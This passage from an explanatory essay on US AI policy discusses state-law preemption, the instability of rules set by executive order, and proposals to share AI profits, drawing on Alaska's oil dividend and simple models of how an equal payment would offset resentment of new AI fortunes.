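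An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the dispute remains open. Hashim expects the next federal bill to override less state law, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive even if Congress adopts a federal standard. Preemption would do little about town vetoes. Trump's order asked for a national law that would leave states free to regulate data center construction and protect children from AI, two of the subjects voters care about most.

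State AI laws are also less chaotic than the industry suggests. New York revised its safety law to resemble California's before the New York law took effect, and a company can follow the stricter rule everywhere. Compliance would cost more if many states wrote conflicting rules, such as one requiring a chatbot to tell parents something that another required it to keep private.

### Rules that change with each election

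The best evidence for this second kind of instability is the fate of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required the developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on the first day of his second term. The White House has changed party at each of the last three presidential elections, so a rule that rests on an executive order is unlikely to last much longer than four years.

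Few of the people who want AI rules would switch parties to get them, so a president can drop a rule without losing many votes. This gives small groups of committed people or donors more influence. Hashim and colleagues note that gun safety and abortion were never among the top five issues for most voters, yet the voters who cared most about them could swing elections. Concern about AI is also growing quickly. AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a poll reported by Gizmodo, but it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

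The two parties disagree less about AI than about most things. Newsweek found that the average Democrat and Republican in Congress held similar views on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They differed on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 on Newsweek's five-point scale and Democrats 1.97. Some Republicans want to compete for voters worried about safety. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Spicer (2026) urges his party to write Trump's AI accord into law before 2028.

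A law would be much harder to undo than an executive order. To repeal it, a future majority would need both houses, the president and usually 60 senators, and neither party has held 60 Senate seats since early 2010. Similar requirements make a law hard to pass in the first place. If Congress passes a moderate, bipartisan bill in the next two years, its rules could outlast several elections. If it fails to and presidents keep governing AI by executive order, the rules will keep changing. Public opinion is compatible with either outcome, since people agree that they want standards but disagree about whom to trust with them.

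### Sharing the gains

Rules on safety and building don't address who gets rich from AI. In a July poll, nearly seven in ten Americans supported requiring AI companies to transfer some of their gains to the public (Diamant, 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*). Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* divides proposals for sharing the gains into those that would tax AI companies and redistribute the income, and those that would spread ownership so that ordinary people receive part of the profits as shareholders. Sanders and Abdul El-Sayed, who ran for the Senate in Michigan, want public ownership in some form, according to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*.

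Taxing profits may raise too little at first. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy with three kinds of workers. AI replaces some of them, such as routine coders. Others, such as machine learning engineers, build it. The rest, such as nurses, use it without being easy to replace. While AI is spreading, their equations imply that

builders' wage ÷ replaceable workers' wage = (A × Φ)^(1/α),

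where A is the productivity of AI, α is the builders' share of the cost of producing it, and Φ is a constant that depends on α. If α is 0.5, doubling A quadruples the ratio. The widening gap is partly between people with similar training, whom Hume would expect to envy each other.

If one company controls AI, its profits initially grow more slowly than the losses of the workers it replaces. A government that wanted to make up those losses would have to tax the pay of the people who build AI as well as the company's profits. Profits seem to fall short in practice too. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion, so a tax on its profits for those months would have raised nothing. A public fund that owned shares could gain before the profits arrived, because share prices reflect expected profits, but it would lose money if those expectations proved too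 high.

### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has run such a fund since 1976, when its voters amended the state constitution so that at least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from oil and minerals goes into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund invests the money in stocks, bonds and other assets around the world, and the legislature may spend the earnings but not the principal. Since 1982 the state has used part of the earnings to pay an equal dividend each year to nearly every resident, including children.

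Under the formula in state law, the state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of the total, halves it and divides the result among the eligible residents. If the five-year income were $15 billion and 630,000 people qualified, each would get $15 billion × 0.21 × 0.5 ÷ 630,000, or $2,500. The actual dividend was $2,072 in 2015.

Alaska's payments seem to have done little harm to employment. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found no effect on the share of people with jobs, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less while the extra spending created jobs for others. A national payment might work differently, since much of what Alaskans buy comes from other states.

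Alaskans have strongly defended the dividend. When the state asked them in 1999 whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, 83% said no. The dividend has two protections that a welfare program for a minority lacks. Everyone gets the same check at about the same time, so everyone notices a cut. Many Alaskans also think of the money as their share of something they own, since the oil lies largely under state land.

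But the dividend has been easier to cut than its reputation suggests. After oil prices collapsed, the state spent much of its savings to cover its deficits. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, and the payment fell to $1,022. The state supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature must approve the payment annually, regardless of the formula. Politicians have argued about the amount ever since, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full payments. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The principal has been much safer because the constitution protects it and can't be changed without a statewide vote.

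An American AI fund would start with weaker protection. Amending the federal constitution is so difficult that Congress would probably create the fund by ordinary law, and a later Congress could spend it. Paying $1,000 a year to 340 million people would cost $340 billion, so a fund that paid out 5% of its value annually would need $6.8 trillion. AI companies also don't belong to the public the way Alaska's oil does. Supporters of a public share often answer that the models learned from the public's writing and data, but a court or a skeptical voter may not accept that this gives the public ownership.

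A fund could also change how voters see regulation, because people who receive a share of AI profits every year have a reason to accept AI and to oppose safety rules that would reduce the payment. Alaska's fund limits this conflict of interest by holding assets around the world. If an AI fund did the same, its dividend would depend less on AI companies, but the fund would also share less of their gains.

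### What an equal payment would do

The effect on resentment depends on whom people compare themselves with. Take again the household that earns $60,000, with γ at 0.5, in a country where AI fortunes have raised the mean income from $90,000 to $108,000. Suppose the government taxes those fortunes and pays every household the same amount, D. The tax and the payments cancel out in the mean, which stays at $108,000. The household feels as well off as before when

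(60,000 + D) ÷ 60,000 = (108,000 ÷ 90,000)^0.5,

which gives a D of about $5,700. Paying that to 130 million households costs some $745 billion a year, or a little less than a third of the AI gains in the example.

Local comparison is much harder to offset. When one of ten neighbors gains $600,000, the local mean rises from $60,000 to $120,000. A payment from outside the neighborhood to all ten households would raise the incomes of the other nine, but it would raise the mean again.

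| Whom the household compares itself with | Felt loss from AI fortunes | Equal payment that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| The national mean | $5,200 | $5,700 |
| The mean of ten neighbors, one newly rich | $17,600 | $37,100 |
| The median of the same ten neighbors | None | None needed |

If people care about rank, an equal payment doesn't help, because it leaves everyone's rank unchanged. The figures also leave out what the money can buy. For a family behind on its power bill, $5,700 is useful whatever the neighbors get. And if people object mainly to a few owners taking all the gains, the sense of owning a share might matter more than the size of the check. Alaska's experience isn't a test of this, because its oil money went into a public fund before it could make a few Alaskans very rich.

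The dividend would do least for people like Adam Woodbury, who could not find an apartment he liked in San Francisco. The AI employees who outbid him would get the same check.
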